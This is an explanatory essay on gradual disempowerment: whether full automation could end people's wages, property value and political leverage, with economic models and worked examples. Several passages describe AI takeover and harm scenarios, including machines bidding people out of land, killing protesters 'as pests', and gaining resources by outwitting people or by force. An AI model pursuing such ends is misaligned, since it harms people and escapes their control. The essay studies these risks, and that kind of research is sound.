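# Could people lose all economic leverage to AI and then decline through neglect?

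## The claim and the steps it depends on

Economic leverage is the power to get things from others because they need one's work, property, taxes or spending. Nearly every adult has some. Employers pay wages because they want work done, shops compete for customers, and governments that depend on taxes benefit when taxpayers are healthy and employed. Some economists and AI researchers argue that artificial intelligence could end this leverage. Full automation means that machines can do every kind of paid work, whether or not anyone uses them for all of it. Under full automation, people could lose their wages, then the value of what they own, then the attention of their governments, and finally the means to live, even if nobody attacked them.

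The worry is older than current AI systems. Korinek and Stiglitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, speculated about how to save humanity from a "Malthusian destiny", a return to conditions where pressure on land and food keeps most people near bare survival. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, gave the worry its usual name and its fullest statement. By October 2026 it had reached the general news, in CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*.

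### The argument from being needed

Kulveit and colleagues start from the observation that economies and governments mostly give people something like what they want. This is partly because people deliberately influence them by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy. The larger reason, they think, is that economies and states have needed human labour and thought to function, so a system that failed to support basic human needs eventually collapsed. They think this protection is easy to overlook because nobody has yet lived in an economy that could do without people.

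Their example is a cup of coffee. A person in a rich country can reliably buy one because farmers, shippers and baristas supply it, mostly out of self-interest, and because the buyer has earned money by doing useful work for others. In the United States, the share of national income paid to people for work, called the labour share, has stayed near 60% for over a century. If AI does the work, workers by default stop receiving that money, and suppliers no longer have a financial reason to serve them.

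A similar argument applies to states. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and one of the paper's six authors, summarized it on the 80,000 Hours podcast: "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." Governments have relied on citizens for taxes, administration and soldiers, which gave them a motive to provide schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs police, and police can refuse an order. A government that taxed AI profits and automated its security forces would no longer depend on people for revenue or enforcement.

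What follows could be mild or severe. In relative disempowerment people stay well off but control a shrinking share of resources. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats the permanent form of this as an endpoint of its own, separate from extinction and from the collapse of civilisation, since people might remain numerous and prosperous throughout. In absolute disempowerment people struggle to meet basic needs while the economy around them is rich. Kulveit and colleagues describe three routes to it:

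- AI systems could outbid people for land, energy and raw materials. Total output rises, yet necessities become unaffordable. Compute, the computing capacity on which AI systems run, takes up ground and electricity that people also want.
- Supply chains for human needs could decay. As people's share of spending falls, firms turn to more profitable AI customers. Some goods first become dearer and later unobtainable, while entertainment might stay cheap.
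- People could lose any part in economic decisions, because markets move too fast and grow too complex for them to follow or regulate.

Exclusion from decisions matters because it would leave people unable to correct the other two problems. It would not starve anyone by itself. Kulveit and colleagues compare excluded people to cattle on an industrial farm, which get food and shelter. The paper's statement that disempowerment "could plausibly lead to human extinction" rests on the premise that human flourishing takes substantial resources in global terms. The statement includes no estimate of how many people would die, or when.

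Duvenaud expects a long comfortable phase before the danger arrives. In an August 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, Duvenaud said the danger would come after the machine economy had doubled enough times to make land or power scarce again. A family living on an acre of land might then look "criminally decadent" to whoever decides how land is used, since the same acre could support perhaps millions of digital minds. But Duvenaud also admitted having no "slam-dunk story" for why people could not keep collecting a small rent forever.

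*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) argues that powerful actors (states, companies and bureaucracies) look after ordinary people because people bring in taxes or profits and can threaten their hold on power. It compares the intelligence curse to the condition of a rentier state, which lives mainly on income from a resource such as oil and taxes its citizens little. Actors whose income comes from AI similarly lose their incentive to invest in people, because schools, salaries and welfare payments no longer bring a return. Drago and Laine expect this curse to be stronger than the oil version, because oil runs out and still takes some human workers to extract. At best, they write, most people would depend on charity from the powerful. At worst, people could not earn even subsistence wages and "no one will step in to save them". Drago and Laine reject the view that this is inevitable,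 and they name Norway as a country that escaped the oil version through good government.

### Five steps, each of which can fail

That worst case runs together several claims that can be true or false separately. Taken apart, the path from full automation to a dying population looks like this:

1. Wages fall below the subsistence wage, the lowest wage that buys the food, shelter and other goods a person needs to stay alive.
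2. People's property stops covering their needs.
3. Governments lose their reason to provide.
4. Nobody else provides.
5. Deaths exceed births for long enough to cause population collapse, meaning a fall of at least half within about three generations that emigration does not explain.

Even if machines can do every job, firms might still hire people where compute is scarce or where customers want a human being, and wages could fall a long way without dropping below subsistence. The wage people need to survive would also fall if machines made food and housing cheap, or rise if land and energy became expensive. Drago and Laine have a fair reply to the point about customers: parents may well go on wanting human teachers, but somebody has to have a reason to fund the school.

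If wages vanish, people fall back on the rest of their endowment, which is the labour power, land, savings and tools a person starts with. The economist Amartya Sen used the word "entitlement" for the goods a person can lawfully obtain by using or trading that endowment, or by receiving transfers on the strength of it. A worker with no savings loses almost the whole entitlement along with the job. A landowner may gain, because AI firms' demand for sites and power raises scarcity rent, the income from owning something whose supply nobody can expand. The same competition for land can ruin tenants, so how far property would protect people depends heavily on who owns what at the start.

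A government might still feed people who have neither wages nor property. Drago and Laine credit the growth of state care over the past few centuries to moral change since the Enlightenment, rising wealth and incentives. AI would weaken the incentives but add to the wealth, and they call its effect on morals complicated. So a government could lose its financial reason to provide for people but keep other reasons, such as pressure from those who can still vote. Kulveit and colleagues respond that this support is itself a danger, because citizens who live on state payments and pay no tax give the state leverage over them. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios show societies sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition.

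If governments stop supporting people, relatives, charities, foreign states and the owners of the machines could still do so. In a very rich economy, keeping a person alive could take a tiny share of output, so a small minority of willing givers might be enough. This depends largely on whether land and energy have become so valuable that feeding people means giving up a great deal else.

As an illustration, someone who gives each step a 70% chance, assuming all the earlier steps have happened, gets about 17% for the whole chain. Kulveit and colleagues would say the later steps are more likely than they look, because economic power brings political influence, which brings more economic power. That is a reason to raise the odds of the later steps, but not to treat them as certain once people have lost their wages.

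### Poverty, excess deaths and collapse

The last step has an arithmetic of its own. For any population over any period,

population at the end = population at the start + births − deaths + net migration

Net migration is arrivals minus departures. It is zero for the world as a whole but can be large for a single region, so a district can empty without anyone dying early.

Poverty affects population size only through births, deaths and migration, and very poor populations often grow. Drago and Laine cite World Bank figures showing that 73.5% of people in the Democratic Republic of the Congo lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. The country also has one of the fastest-growing populations in the world.

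Excess deaths, those above the number expected from earlier or comparable periods, are a separate outcome. Suppose a population of a million has 16 births and 8 deaths per thousand each year, and so grows by 8,000 a year. If the death rate doubles, 8,000 more people die each year, which is a catastrophe, but the population only stops growing. To halve in 80 years, it would have to shrink by almost 0.9% a year. With births unchanged, that would take close to 25 deaths per thousand, about three times the starting rate, for the whole 80 years. A single famine that kills one person in twenty would not cause such a decline, because a population growing at 1% a year recovers from that loss in about five years.

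A population can also collapse without excess deaths. The total fertility rate is the average number of children a woman would have at current birth rates, and about 2.1 keeps a population constant. At a steady 1.65, each generation is about a fifth smaller than the one before, and after three generations the number of births falls by roughly half. Comfortable people who choose small families could cause this decline while keeping their wages, property and governments. Falling births therefore support the claim only where deprivation causes them.

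People who publish probabilities seldom make these distinctions. Duvenaud gives a 70–80% chance of "doom" by 2100, by which he means the destruction of much of what humanity values. That is a far wider category than mass death from deprivation.

### Where neglect ends and violence begins

Neglect means failing to provide or protect what people need to live, without an attack or a deliberate policy of killing. A government neglects people if it lets food prices rise beyond what they can afford and does nothing. If it also sends police to clear them off farmland, or posts guards at a full granary, some would call the resulting deaths neglect and others would call them killing. People have disagreed in the same way about real famines.

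Some AI scenarios combine neglect with killing. In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) sort imagined human extinctions by whether anyone intended to kill. In their unintentional case, machine owners find it more profitable to cover farmland with solar panels than to grow food, and most of the people still alive starve within a few years. Some people protest violently, and machines kill them "as pests". Critch and Tsimerman leave out extinction through falling births, partly because killing is more abrupt.

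Forecasts depend on which causes of extinction count as neglect. *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (Critch, 2024) describes "industrial dehumanization", in which automated industries come to sustain one another and stop relying on people as producers or consumers. Kulveit and colleagues report that Critch put the chance of extinction by this path at about 50%. Because Critch's list of possible causes includes armed conflict as well as pollution and the exhaustion of resources, the chance of extinction through neglect alone would have to be lower.

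### Losing power without being ruined

Matthew Barnett, who has written on AI and wages for the research group Epoch AI, replied to Kulveit's forum post of *Gradual Disempowerment* on the day it appeared, 30 January 2025. Barnett argued that groups often lose relative power as economies grow, but that one group's gain need not be another's loss. The aristocracy lost influence because of the industrial revolution, for example, but individual aristocrats did not necessarily end up worse off. Drago and Laine quote Barnett's guess of a roughly one in three chance that wages will fall below subsistence before 2045. Barnett thinks people could lose that much and still live well.

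Millidge (2025), in *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, used the same aristocrats to argue the opposite. They owned most of the capital and controlled politics when the industrial revolution began, but within one or two centuries they had become minor players or irrelevant, because factories and railways had replaced land as the most important property. Readers of the essay disagreed over whether the nobles' heirs stayed rich. Duvenaud's impression is that the English aristocracy ended up "a little bit poorer in absolute terms".

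These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Millidge is describing a lost share of power and Barnett a standard of living, and aristocrats could lose power and become slightly poorer without being in danger of starving. None of the accounts gives figures. The example shows that a class can lose its dominance and keep enough to live on, at least where the change was peaceful, but Millidge notes that in many countries it was violent. The example is weak evidence about people who start with no land or shares, and the aristocrats could also have taken jobs.

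### What kind of evidence bears on each step

No economy has reached full automation, so the main evidence about wages and property values comes from economic models, whose reliability depends on their assumptions about what stays scarce. Working horses are a real case of labour losing most of its market value, but they owned nothing and could not vote, so their case cannot show how much property or politics would help people.

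Oil states are evidence on whether governments provide for citizens whose taxes they do not need. Poor relief, pensions and foreign aid show who has provided for people without income, and whether the providers wanted something in return. Famines in which food was available show how people die when they lose the means to get it and help does not come, so they are evidence about both relief and deaths. Evidence on the final step, decline, comes from histories of populations that lost their land or livelihood, and from studies of how job loss and cash payments affect deaths and births. In the histories, the effects of disease and violence are hard to separate from those of want. The studies measure effects more cleanly, but in societies where most other people still had work.

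## Economic models of wages under full automation

Economists disagree about whether full automation would push wages below subsistence. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, judged this more likely than not within a century. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, argued that average wages would end up higher than before automation. Both start from the standard theory of what determines wages.

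### The marginal product of labour

Suppose a bakery with one oven employs two bakers. A third baker would let it make some more bread, and that extra bread is the third baker's marginal product: the additional output from one more unit of labour when ovens, premises and recipes stay the same. In a competitive market the wage tends towards the marginal product. No employer gains by paying more than a worker adds, and an employer who pays less loses staff to rivals. For an economy with output Y and labour L,

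wage = ∂Y/∂L

A fourth baker at the same oven adds less bread than the third did, so the marginal product of labour falls as labour increases. A second oven or a better recipe raises it again.

In this calculation, a machine that can do everything a baker does counts as another baker. If such machines multiply faster than ovens, each baker, human or machine, adds less output, and the human baker's wage falls. If ovens and recipes keep pace with the machines, the wage need not fall.

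### Barnett: more workers on the same land

Barnett considers artificial general intelligence (AGI), technology that can substitute for people in every kind of work. At first the scarce input may be ordinary capital. Doubling the American railway network would take years of planning and permits, while the world's supply of compute has been doubling every few years. AI workers could therefore become plentiful long before the railways and factories they need. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) makes this point formally. In its model, when AI is a perfect substitute for labour and other capital stays constant, adding AI lowers both the wage and the return on AI.

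This shortage may not last, because AI could also help build infrastructure and do research. Barnett thinks wages could plausibly rise for many years after AGI arrives. The pessimism is about the long run, when the scarce inputs are land and energy, which investment cannot expand. If production needs land, doubling both the workforce and the capital stock less than doubles output, which economists call decreasing returns to scale. In agricultural societies, this meant that population growth kept pushing wages back to subsistence for thousands of years. Innovation has outpaced population growth since the Industrial Revolution, but Barnett argues that this cannot continue forever. Productivity growth of just 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

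AI would also remove a safeguard against wages staying below subsistence. In an economy where only people work, wages that low kill workers, which makes labour scarcer and pushes wages back up. AI workers do not need food, and their number can keep growing as long as their output covers the cost of running them. The floor under wages then becomes the energy cost of an AI, which could be much lower than the cost of keeping a person alive.

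Barnett puts the chance of wages falling below subsistence at 1 in 3 within 20 years and roughly 2 in 3 within 100. These estimates do not come from a formula, but they allow for laws that protect human jobs, customers who prefer human workers, and a period in which people do not trust AI to manage and govern. They cover wages rather than welfare, and Barnett explicitly does not predict starvation, since people could have dividends, state payments or charity.

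### A worked example

A simple production function shows how large these effects might be:

Y = A L^0.6 K^0.3 T^0.1

L counts human and AI workers together, K is capital such as machines and buildings, T is land, and A is technology. The exponents add up to 1, so doubling all three inputs doubles output. In a competitive market, the exponents are also shares of income, so workers of both kinds receive 60% of output, owners of capital 30% and landowners 10%. Now L and K grow 100-fold while A and T stay unchanged.

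- Output rises by a factor of 100^0.9, or about 63.
- The wage is 0.6 Y/L. Output is 63 times larger but there are 100 times as many workers, so the wage in goods falls by 37%.
- Land rent is 0.1 Y/T, and it rises about 63-fold.
- The wage divided by the rent is 6T/L, so the amount of land that a day's pay can rent falls by 99%.

If capital had not grown at all, the wage in goods would have fallen by 84%, which is the short-run danger in Barnett's argument. If land had also grown 100-fold, the wage would not have changed.

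Better technology (a higher A) raises wages and rents in the same proportion, so it can offset the loss in the goods a wage can buy but not the loss in the land it can rent.

| Technology (A) | Wage in goods | Land rent | Wage measured in land |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.63 times the old level | 63 times | 0.01 times |
| Up 58% | Unchanged | 100 times | 0.01 times |
| Up tenfold | 6.3 times | 631 times | 0.01 times |

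When labour and capital grow at the same rate, technology (A) has to grow only about a tenth as fast to keep wages steady. For example, if both grew by 30% a year, technology would have to improve by about 2.7% a year.

How much food the wage buys depends on land's share of the cost of food. If rent were the whole cost, yields per acre would have to rise 100-fold to make up for the fall in the wage. If land instead accounts for a fifth of the cost and ordinary goods for the rest, then with A unchanged, food becomes about 2.3 times as expensive and the wage measured in food falls by 72%. Productivity in food production would have to rise about 3.6-fold to restore it.

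Whether a fall of that size is dangerous depends on the worker's starting wage. Someone earning twice the subsistence wage would drop below it, while someone earning 20 times subsistence would still eat comfortably. With no improvement in technology, labour and capital would have to grow about 44,000-fold before the higher earner's pay fell to subsistence. If rent were the whole cost of food, 20-fold growth would be enough. So whether the same production function gives cause for alarm depends on how much land a person's basic needs take up.

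An exponent of 0.1 for land may also be too high. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, report that natural resources receive less than 5% of income and that this share is not noticeably rising. With an exponent of 0.05, the hundredfold expansion lowers the wage in goods by only 21%. Trammell and Korinek also doubt that a hard resource limit will bind in the foreseeable future, since people use energy less than one five-thousandth as fast as sunlight delivers it to the Earth's surface. But the resource share is low in today's economy, and if producers cannot easily economise on land or minerals as these become scarce, it will rise towards all of income. A function with constant exponents would then understate the fall in wages.

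### Restrepo: wages tied to the price of compute

Restrepo, an economist at Yale University, assumes that for every kind of work, some finite amount of compute can replace a person doing it, and that the supply of compute grows without limit. The first assumption includes physical work, for which "compute" means a bundle of computing and energy, and work such as therapy, where an AI might need a lot of extra compute to make up for the missing human touch.

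Restrepo divides work into bottleneck and supplementary work. Work is a bottleneck if output cannot grow indefinitely unless the quantity of that work also grows or its value rises without limit. Likely examples are feeding and housing people, producing energy, advancing science and keeping order. Work is supplementary if the economy can keep growing while the quantity of that work stays fixed and its price stays within bounds. Restrepo suggests crafts, hospitality and the courts as examples, and says academic economics may be one too.

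Growing compute eventually takes over all bottleneck work, though people may still do some of it alongside machines. Some supplementary work may stay entirely with people, because using compute for it would cost more than it is worth. Output then becomes roughly a sum:

output = value of a unit of compute × (machine compute + compute that human workers save) + output of the remaining human-only work

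Restrepo derives wages from this. Employing an accountant frees the compute that would be needed to replace them, and competition pushes the accountant's pay up to what that compute can earn elsewhere. People in work still done only by humans are paid less than the compute needed to replace them could earn, since otherwise firms would replace them. Wages do not fall to zero as compute grows, because Restrepo assumes constant returns, meaning that doubling both compute and labour doubles output however large the economy already is. The value of a unit of compute therefore settles at a constant level, and so do wages.

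Output keeps growing while wages level off, so labour's share of income falls towards zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations per second, that all the world's computers can perform about 10^21, and that computing capacity could one day reach 10^54. Eight billion brains together perform about 10^26 to 10^28, still far more than today's computers. At 10^54, human work would account for less than one part in 10^26 of the total.

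Workers can still earn a good income from a tiny share of an enormous output. *Resolving the automation paradox* (Autor and Kausik, 2026) shows that under constant returns, wages are highest at some intermediate labour share, and estimates that the share is above that level in the United States and eleven other industrialised countries. It attributes 16% of American real wage growth between 1954 and 2019 to the fall in labour's share. The result also implies that once the share is below the wage-maximising level, further falls reduce wages.

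Restrepo's claim that average wages would exceed those before AGI rests on a thought experiment. A small group of workers moves to a zone without AI, where they work as people did before AGI and produce as much as they did then. A competitive economy already arranges work to maximise output, so the move cannot increase the total. The group must therefore have been adding at least as much before it moved. Since workers earn what they add, average wages in the AI economy must be at least as high as they were before AGI.

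The proof covers total wages, so some workers can lose while others gain. It also starts from an economy with no compute, whereas people today already work alongside a great deal of automation. In *Discussion*, a commentary on the paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) consider the benefit to workers "much less assured" when the comparison is with the present. They cite evidence that wages fall when machines take over the most expert part of a job. They also doubt that workers would still receive their marginal product if the owners of AI firms gained overwhelming political power.

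### Wages that rise before they collapse

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models the years before full automation, which Barnett's formula and Restrepo's end state do not describe. It treats all work as a set of small tasks that the economy needs in combination, with machines taking over increasingly complex ones. Early automation helps workers because machines do part of the work cheaply and output grows, while production still depends on tasks that only people can do. Later, too few of those tasks remain to employ everyone. Some workers have to take work that machines also do, and competition among workers then pulls everyone's wage down to the cost of using a machine for the same work.

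As automation advances, wages can rise and then fall abruptly. In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, capital is ten times as plentiful as labour and tasks are poor substitutes for one another. Wages climb steeply until machines do about 80% of tasks, then fall by about 85% as the machines' share goes from 83% to 91%. Workers looking at past wages just before the fall would see only gains.

Saving and investment can delay a collapse in wages, because more capital makes labour relatively scarce. Korinek and Suh simulated wages under several schedules of automation. When full automation took 20 years, wages grew slightly and then collapsed before it was complete. When it took five years, wages collapsed after about three. In another simulation, a burst of automation left a long tail of tasks to people. Wages collapsed, then began to recover around the ninth year, once enough capital had accumulated.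 When machines took over a small, constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, wages rose indefinitely.

That last result no longer holds when Korinek and Suh add an input in fixed supply, such as minerals, that receives 10% of income. Under the same slow automation, wages peak after about ten years, and after 25 years labour is no longer scarce. The fixed input limits how much capital is worth accumulating, so automation eventually outpaces capital accumulation even though some tasks always remain for people.

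When wages collapse in this model, they fall to what a machine earns, which could be high or low. Philip Trammell, an economist at Stanford, argues in *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages* (2025) that Korinek and Suh's calculation of where wages end up depends on an arbitrary choice in how they let machines become perfect substitutes for people. An equally defensible choice would give a very different level. Trammell reports that he confirmed in discussion with Korinek that nothing in particular justifies the choice. The simulations are therefore better evidence about how wages would change over time than about whether people could live on the final wage.

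Restrepo also finds that the path of wages depends on what holds automation back. If compute is scarce, total wages rise smoothly. If know-how is lacking, firms automate each task as soon as it becomes possible, and the wages of people with that skill can drop suddenly. Automating some of these workers' tasks can raise or lower their pay, but automating the last task that only they could do always lowers it, because they have no other such task to move to.

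Models of partial automation describe the early part of this path. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic's research institute, covers only the period to 2030 and leaves out rapid progress in robotics. In its extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, and labour's share of income falls from 60% to 45%. Wages are 11.5% lower in cognitive occupations than they would have been without AI, and 34% higher in all other occupations. Those gains depend on there being work, such as construction, that AI does not yet do.

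### Good pay in the last jobs

*Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (Edhan and Hellman, October 2026) examines what happens to labour income as the last human tasks disappear. Near full automation, total labour income in the model is approximately the product of three things: the fraction of tasks that still need people, how much AI raises people's productivity at those tasks, and a term for the amounts of capital, human labour and artificial labour. The fraction of tasks shrinks towards zero. If it shrinks fast enough to outweigh growth in the other two, total labour income vanishes; otherwise it survives.

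Jobs disappear more slowly than tasks, because a job consists of several tasks and needs a person until machines can do all of them. If machines can do 99% of tasks and a job consists of ten unrelated ones, about 10% of jobs still need a person. As automation nears completion, both the number of these jobs and total labour income shrink in proportion to the remaining tasks. Because both shrink at the same rate, pay per remaining job can hold steady or even rise while total labour income goes to zero. Rising pay among those still employed would therefore be poor evidence that people in general could live by working.

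Labour income can vanish in Edhan and Hellman's model even though it has constant returns and no land, which seems to contradict Restrepo. The two models differ in what displaced workers can do. In Edhan and Hellman's, human labour contributes only through tasks that machines have not taken over, so at full automation an extra worker adds nothing. In Restrepo's, a displaced worker can still do a machine's job and save some compute. Restrepo's assumption seems better for work that a person can do separately, such as translating a document, but it is less convincing where a slow human step would hold up an automated process.

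In Edhan and Hellman's model, adding artificial labour raises total human labour income if firms can't easily substitute it for human labour, and lowers that income if they can. If capital receives a third of income, the threshold is an elasticity of substitution of 3, at which firms use 3% more artificial labour per unit of human labour when human labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to artificial labour.

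### Comparative advantage

A common reply to such worries is that people will always have something to sell. Under the principle of comparative advantage, which goes back to the economist David Ricardo, two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything, because each can specialise in what it gives up least to produce.

The principle of comparative advantage is correct, but it does not guarantee that people can earn enough to live on. Suppose a machine can translate 100 documents or produce 200 meals a day, and a person can translate one document or produce one meal. Each document the machine translates means two fewer meals, while each document the person translates means only one fewer, so the person should translate and trade for food. A day's translation would trade for at most two meals, which is twice what the person could produce alone but too little for someone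 who needs three meals a day to survive.

Pethokoukis (2022), in *5 Quick Questions for … Economist Anton Korinek on AI*, put the comparative advantage objection to Korinek, who answered that the theory predicts beneficial exchange but not terms good enough to live on. Barnett makes the same point about jobs. Anyone can find work at a low enough wage, so the existence of jobs is weak evidence that people could live on what they earn. Restrepo explains why people would not keep a protected line of work either. An economy that left one bottleneck entirely to people would stop growing when they ran out of hours, so machines have to do some of that work. An AI economy trading with people would be like a very large country trading with a small one, where the large country often makes both goods and its costs set their prices.

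### Which scarce inputs divide the models

Trammell argues that employers could still pay decent wages even if a robot could do the same work for a kilowatt-hour of electricity, because a kilowatt-hour that could do a day's work would be worth a great deal and priced accordingly. Under constant returns, adding robots is like adding immigrants with the same skills as everyone else, and wages return to where they were once capital has grown to match. Robots reliably lower wages only if they are close to perfect substitutes for people and the economy has decreasing returns, for instance because each worker has fewer natural resources to work with. Barnett commented on the post that these were almost exactly the conditions in the January article.

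Restrepo's argument about a no-AI zone depends heavily on the second condition. In the worked example, a group of people working in the old way used to spend a tenth of its output on land. After the hundredfold expansion, the rent on the same land is 63 times higher, which is more than six times everything the group produces, so it can no longer afford to live as it did before. Restrepo concedes that the argument fails if the economy relies on other finite resources, because the zone would have to compete for them, but answers that AGI would also help to expand the supply of land and energy. Thompson and colleagues consider constant returns to labour and compute alone a strong assumption. They say that AI would have to replace materials, space and energy as well as labour to produce Restrepo's results.

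Besides land, workers might be unable to afford the tools they need, because investors may prefer to build robots. Trammell and Korinek describe an economy in which one sector uses only robots and another combines people with equipment. As robots become more productive, capital moves out of the equipment that people use, and wages can fall even under constant returns. If equipment earns a third of the income in the human sector, a fourfold rise in robot productivity halves the wage, unless human work has become more productive too. Because of this effect, Trammell is perhaps more pessimistic about wages than Barnett.

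Barnett and Restrepo therefore differ on whether anything besides compute and human skill stays scarce. If land, energy and materials can expand along with compute, Restrepo's conclusion holds and average wages need not fall. But wages fall as AI workers multiply, and can drop below human subsistence, if those inputs cannot keep up and technology stops compensating. Natural resources now receive a low share of income, which supports Restrepo's view for an economy not much larger than today's. Trammell accepts constant returns as a reasonable approximation for the same reason, but only near present conditions. Barnett's long-run argument is about an economy many times larger, so wages could rise for decades and still end up below subsistence.

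Even in that case, Restrepo argues, wages and income from land and other scarce resources would together add up to more than before. That would help only people who owned some of those resources.

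## Economic models of what people's property would be worth

Someone without wages can live on rent, dividends or interest if they own something that yields enough. Property could fail to give this protection in four ways:

- A person may never have owned any.
- Other owners may accumulate faster, so that a fixed holding becomes a shrinking share of the total. This is dilution.
- The price of necessities may rise faster than the income from the property.
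- Someone may seize the property, or courts and police may stop enforcing the owner's title to it.

### Three households

The production function from the wage models shows how much the value of property depends on its type. If labour (human and AI) and capital again grow 100-fold while land and technology stay the same, total output and the rent on each acre both rise about 63-fold.

One household owns the land that feeds it, so it can keep eating no matter what happens to prices. If it leases out a tenth of the land, it receives more than six times what all the land used to earn. That rent pays for tools, seed and any food the household no longer grows.

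Another household owns a few machines, or shares in a firm that pays out all its profits, and spends the whole income. Because the number of machines has grown 100-fold and output only 63-fold, the household's income shrinks just as the wage did. It buys 37% fewer goods, about 1/100 as much land and, if land is again a fifth of the cost of food, 72% less food. A family whose income once bought ten times the food it needed can still buy almost three times as much as it needs, but a family that started with three times as much goes hungry.

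Reinvesting would protect this household, but only if it can afford to. If machines return 40% a year and the economy's stock of them grows by 30%, the household has to reinvest three-quarters of its income to keep its share of the machines, leaving a quarter to live on.

The last household owns nothing, so it depends on transfers as soon as its wages fail.

The same scarcity of land that would impoverish workers would enrich landowners. An acre's rent is what one more acre would add to output, and an extra acre adds far more when there are 100 times as many workers and machines to use it. An extra worker adds less because there is less land for each worker to use. Korinek and Stiglitz conclude that, in the long run, once machines can reproduce labour, all the benefits of progress go to the owners of things that nobody can reproduce. A government could tax landowners' income without shrinking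 the supply of land.

### Who owns what today

Many people would start with little or no property. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, by Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025), reports that about a quarter of people in the United States have no wealth or owe more than they own, and that 42% held no shares in 2022. The richest 1% of households own 54% of the public shares that American households hold, and the poorer half own 1%. On the Gini scale, which runs from 0 for perfect equality to 1 when one person has everything, income before redistribution scores 0.42, wealth 0.75 and share ownership probably well over 0.9.

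About half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans is real estate, typically a home. Trammell and Patel consider a cheap house less suited to profiting from automation than almost any other asset, because it plays no part in making computers, robots or energy. Little of its price is for land, either. The median American house costs as much as 400 acres of pasture in Montana. But a house is more useful for survival than this comparison suggests, because people who live in their own home are safe from rising rents, although they still have to buy food.

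Worldwide, the richest tenth own three-quarters of all wealth and the poorer half own 2%, according to the *Executive Summary* of the World Inequality Lab's 2026 report. People in that half own about €6,500 ($7,550) each on average, as reported in Bloomberg's *World’s Rich Own Triple The Wealth Of Poorest Half, Study Finds* (2025). At a 5% return, $7,550 yields about $1 a day, roughly a third of the World Bank's current poverty line of $3 a day. Trammell and Patel expect returns many times higher than 5% under full automation. At 50%, the same sum would yield about $10 a day, which could keep someone alive at today's food prices. But the average includes people who own nothing, and property such as a hut or a cow would not earn as much as shares in a robot factory.

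UBS's *Global Wealth Report 2026* (2026) found that the proportion of adults with less than $10,000 in wealth fell from almost 75% in 2000 to just over 41% in 2025. During those years, poor countries could grow quickly by importing equipment for workers they were using inefficiently. Trammell and Patel expect this catch-up growth to end when machines replace the workers. Each country's income per person would then stay roughly proportional to its starting capital, except in countries rich in the right natural resources.

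### Humans and machines as two populations

Korinek (2018), in *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*, modelled an economy in which machines, like humans, can own things. Both are populations that supply labour and use resources to maintain themselves and multiply. People need food and housing, while machines need electricity and silicon. Each population grows when its members get more than their subsistence level and shrinks when they get less.

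The machines need not be conscious, or even look like machines. Korinek suggests that large technology companies are an early example, because they spend heavily on maintaining and improving themselves and their shareholders have very limited control.

In the simplest version, both populations work with one fixed resource, T, such as land:

Y = T^α (A_h L_h + A_m L_m)^(1−α)

L_h and L_m are the numbers of humans and machines, A_h and A_m are their productivities, and α is the share of output that goes to whoever owns the land. If each human needs s_h to subsist and each machine s_m, both populations hold steady when output exactly covers their upkeep:

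s_h L_h + s_m L_m = Y

Many combinations of humans and machines satisfy this equation. For example, suppose the land could support 100 people if there were no machines, half of output goes to landowners, and a machine does ten times a person's work for the same upkeep.

| People | Machines | People's share of land rent |
|---|---|---|
| 278 | 222 | 100% |
| 100 | 800 | 21% |
| 0 | 1,000 | 0% |

When people own all the land, machines almost triple the number of people it can support. The machines earn just enough to cover their own upkeep, so Korinek describes them as "emancipated but broke". When machines own all the land, there are no people. Human wages cover only a tenth of a person's upkeep even in the top row, and less than 6% in the middle row, so the rest has to come from rent.

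If machines go on becoming more productive, Korinek concludes, human wages and numbers both tend to zero unless at least one of three conditions holds:

- Machines have no property rights, so people receive all income beyond the machines' upkeep.
- Machines have no use for any of the fixed resources that go into human necessities.
- Machines cannot do without something that only human labour can produce.

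Full automation rules out the last condition, and machines that run on electricity and stand on land do not meet the second, so only the ownership condition remains. The case of the landowning household suggests that people could survive while owning much less than everything, as long as they kept enough land. *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy* (Korinek, 2018) presents a later version of the model, in which machines can gain resources through the market by being more productive and more patient than people, or outside the market by outwitting people or using force.

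### Does an economy need human customers?

Korinek argues that an economy could run without human demand, and calls it a fallacy that firms would have to keep people solvent in order to have buyers. In the bottom row of the table, 1,000 machines produce and use everything. For example, a power company sells electricity to a data centre, the data centre sells computation to a mine, and the mine sells copper to the power company, so every seller has a customer who can pay. Korinek repeated the argument in a more recent lecture, *The Economics of Transformative AI*.

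A baby-food company would certainly lose money if parents had none to spend. But its owners could close it and invest in copper, so its losses would give no one else in the economy a reason to support parents. The model shows only that an economy without people could sustain itself. Whether one would develop depends on who owns the scarce resources. Spending by rich people could also keep an economy active while others had nothing.

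### The "Malthusian destiny" and its remedies

Korinek and Stiglitz used the two-population model to explore what might happen if people could not assert ownership over superintelligent AI. People are at a disadvantage in competing with AI because raising a child still takes about as much food and housing as it used to, while the computing power a dollar buys has doubled roughly every two years.

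At first, people as a whole would gain. AI entities would mainly need things of little interest to people, such as silicon, and would sell people their products cheaply. As AI entities multiplied, they would bid up the price of land and energy, and people would have to consume less. Korinek and Stiglitz do not think people would necessarily starve. The human population would also shrink if enough people decided they could not afford the space and education they wanted for their children. Deprivation would be causing this decline, but that would be hard to recognise, since birth rates have also fallen in countries that were getting richer.

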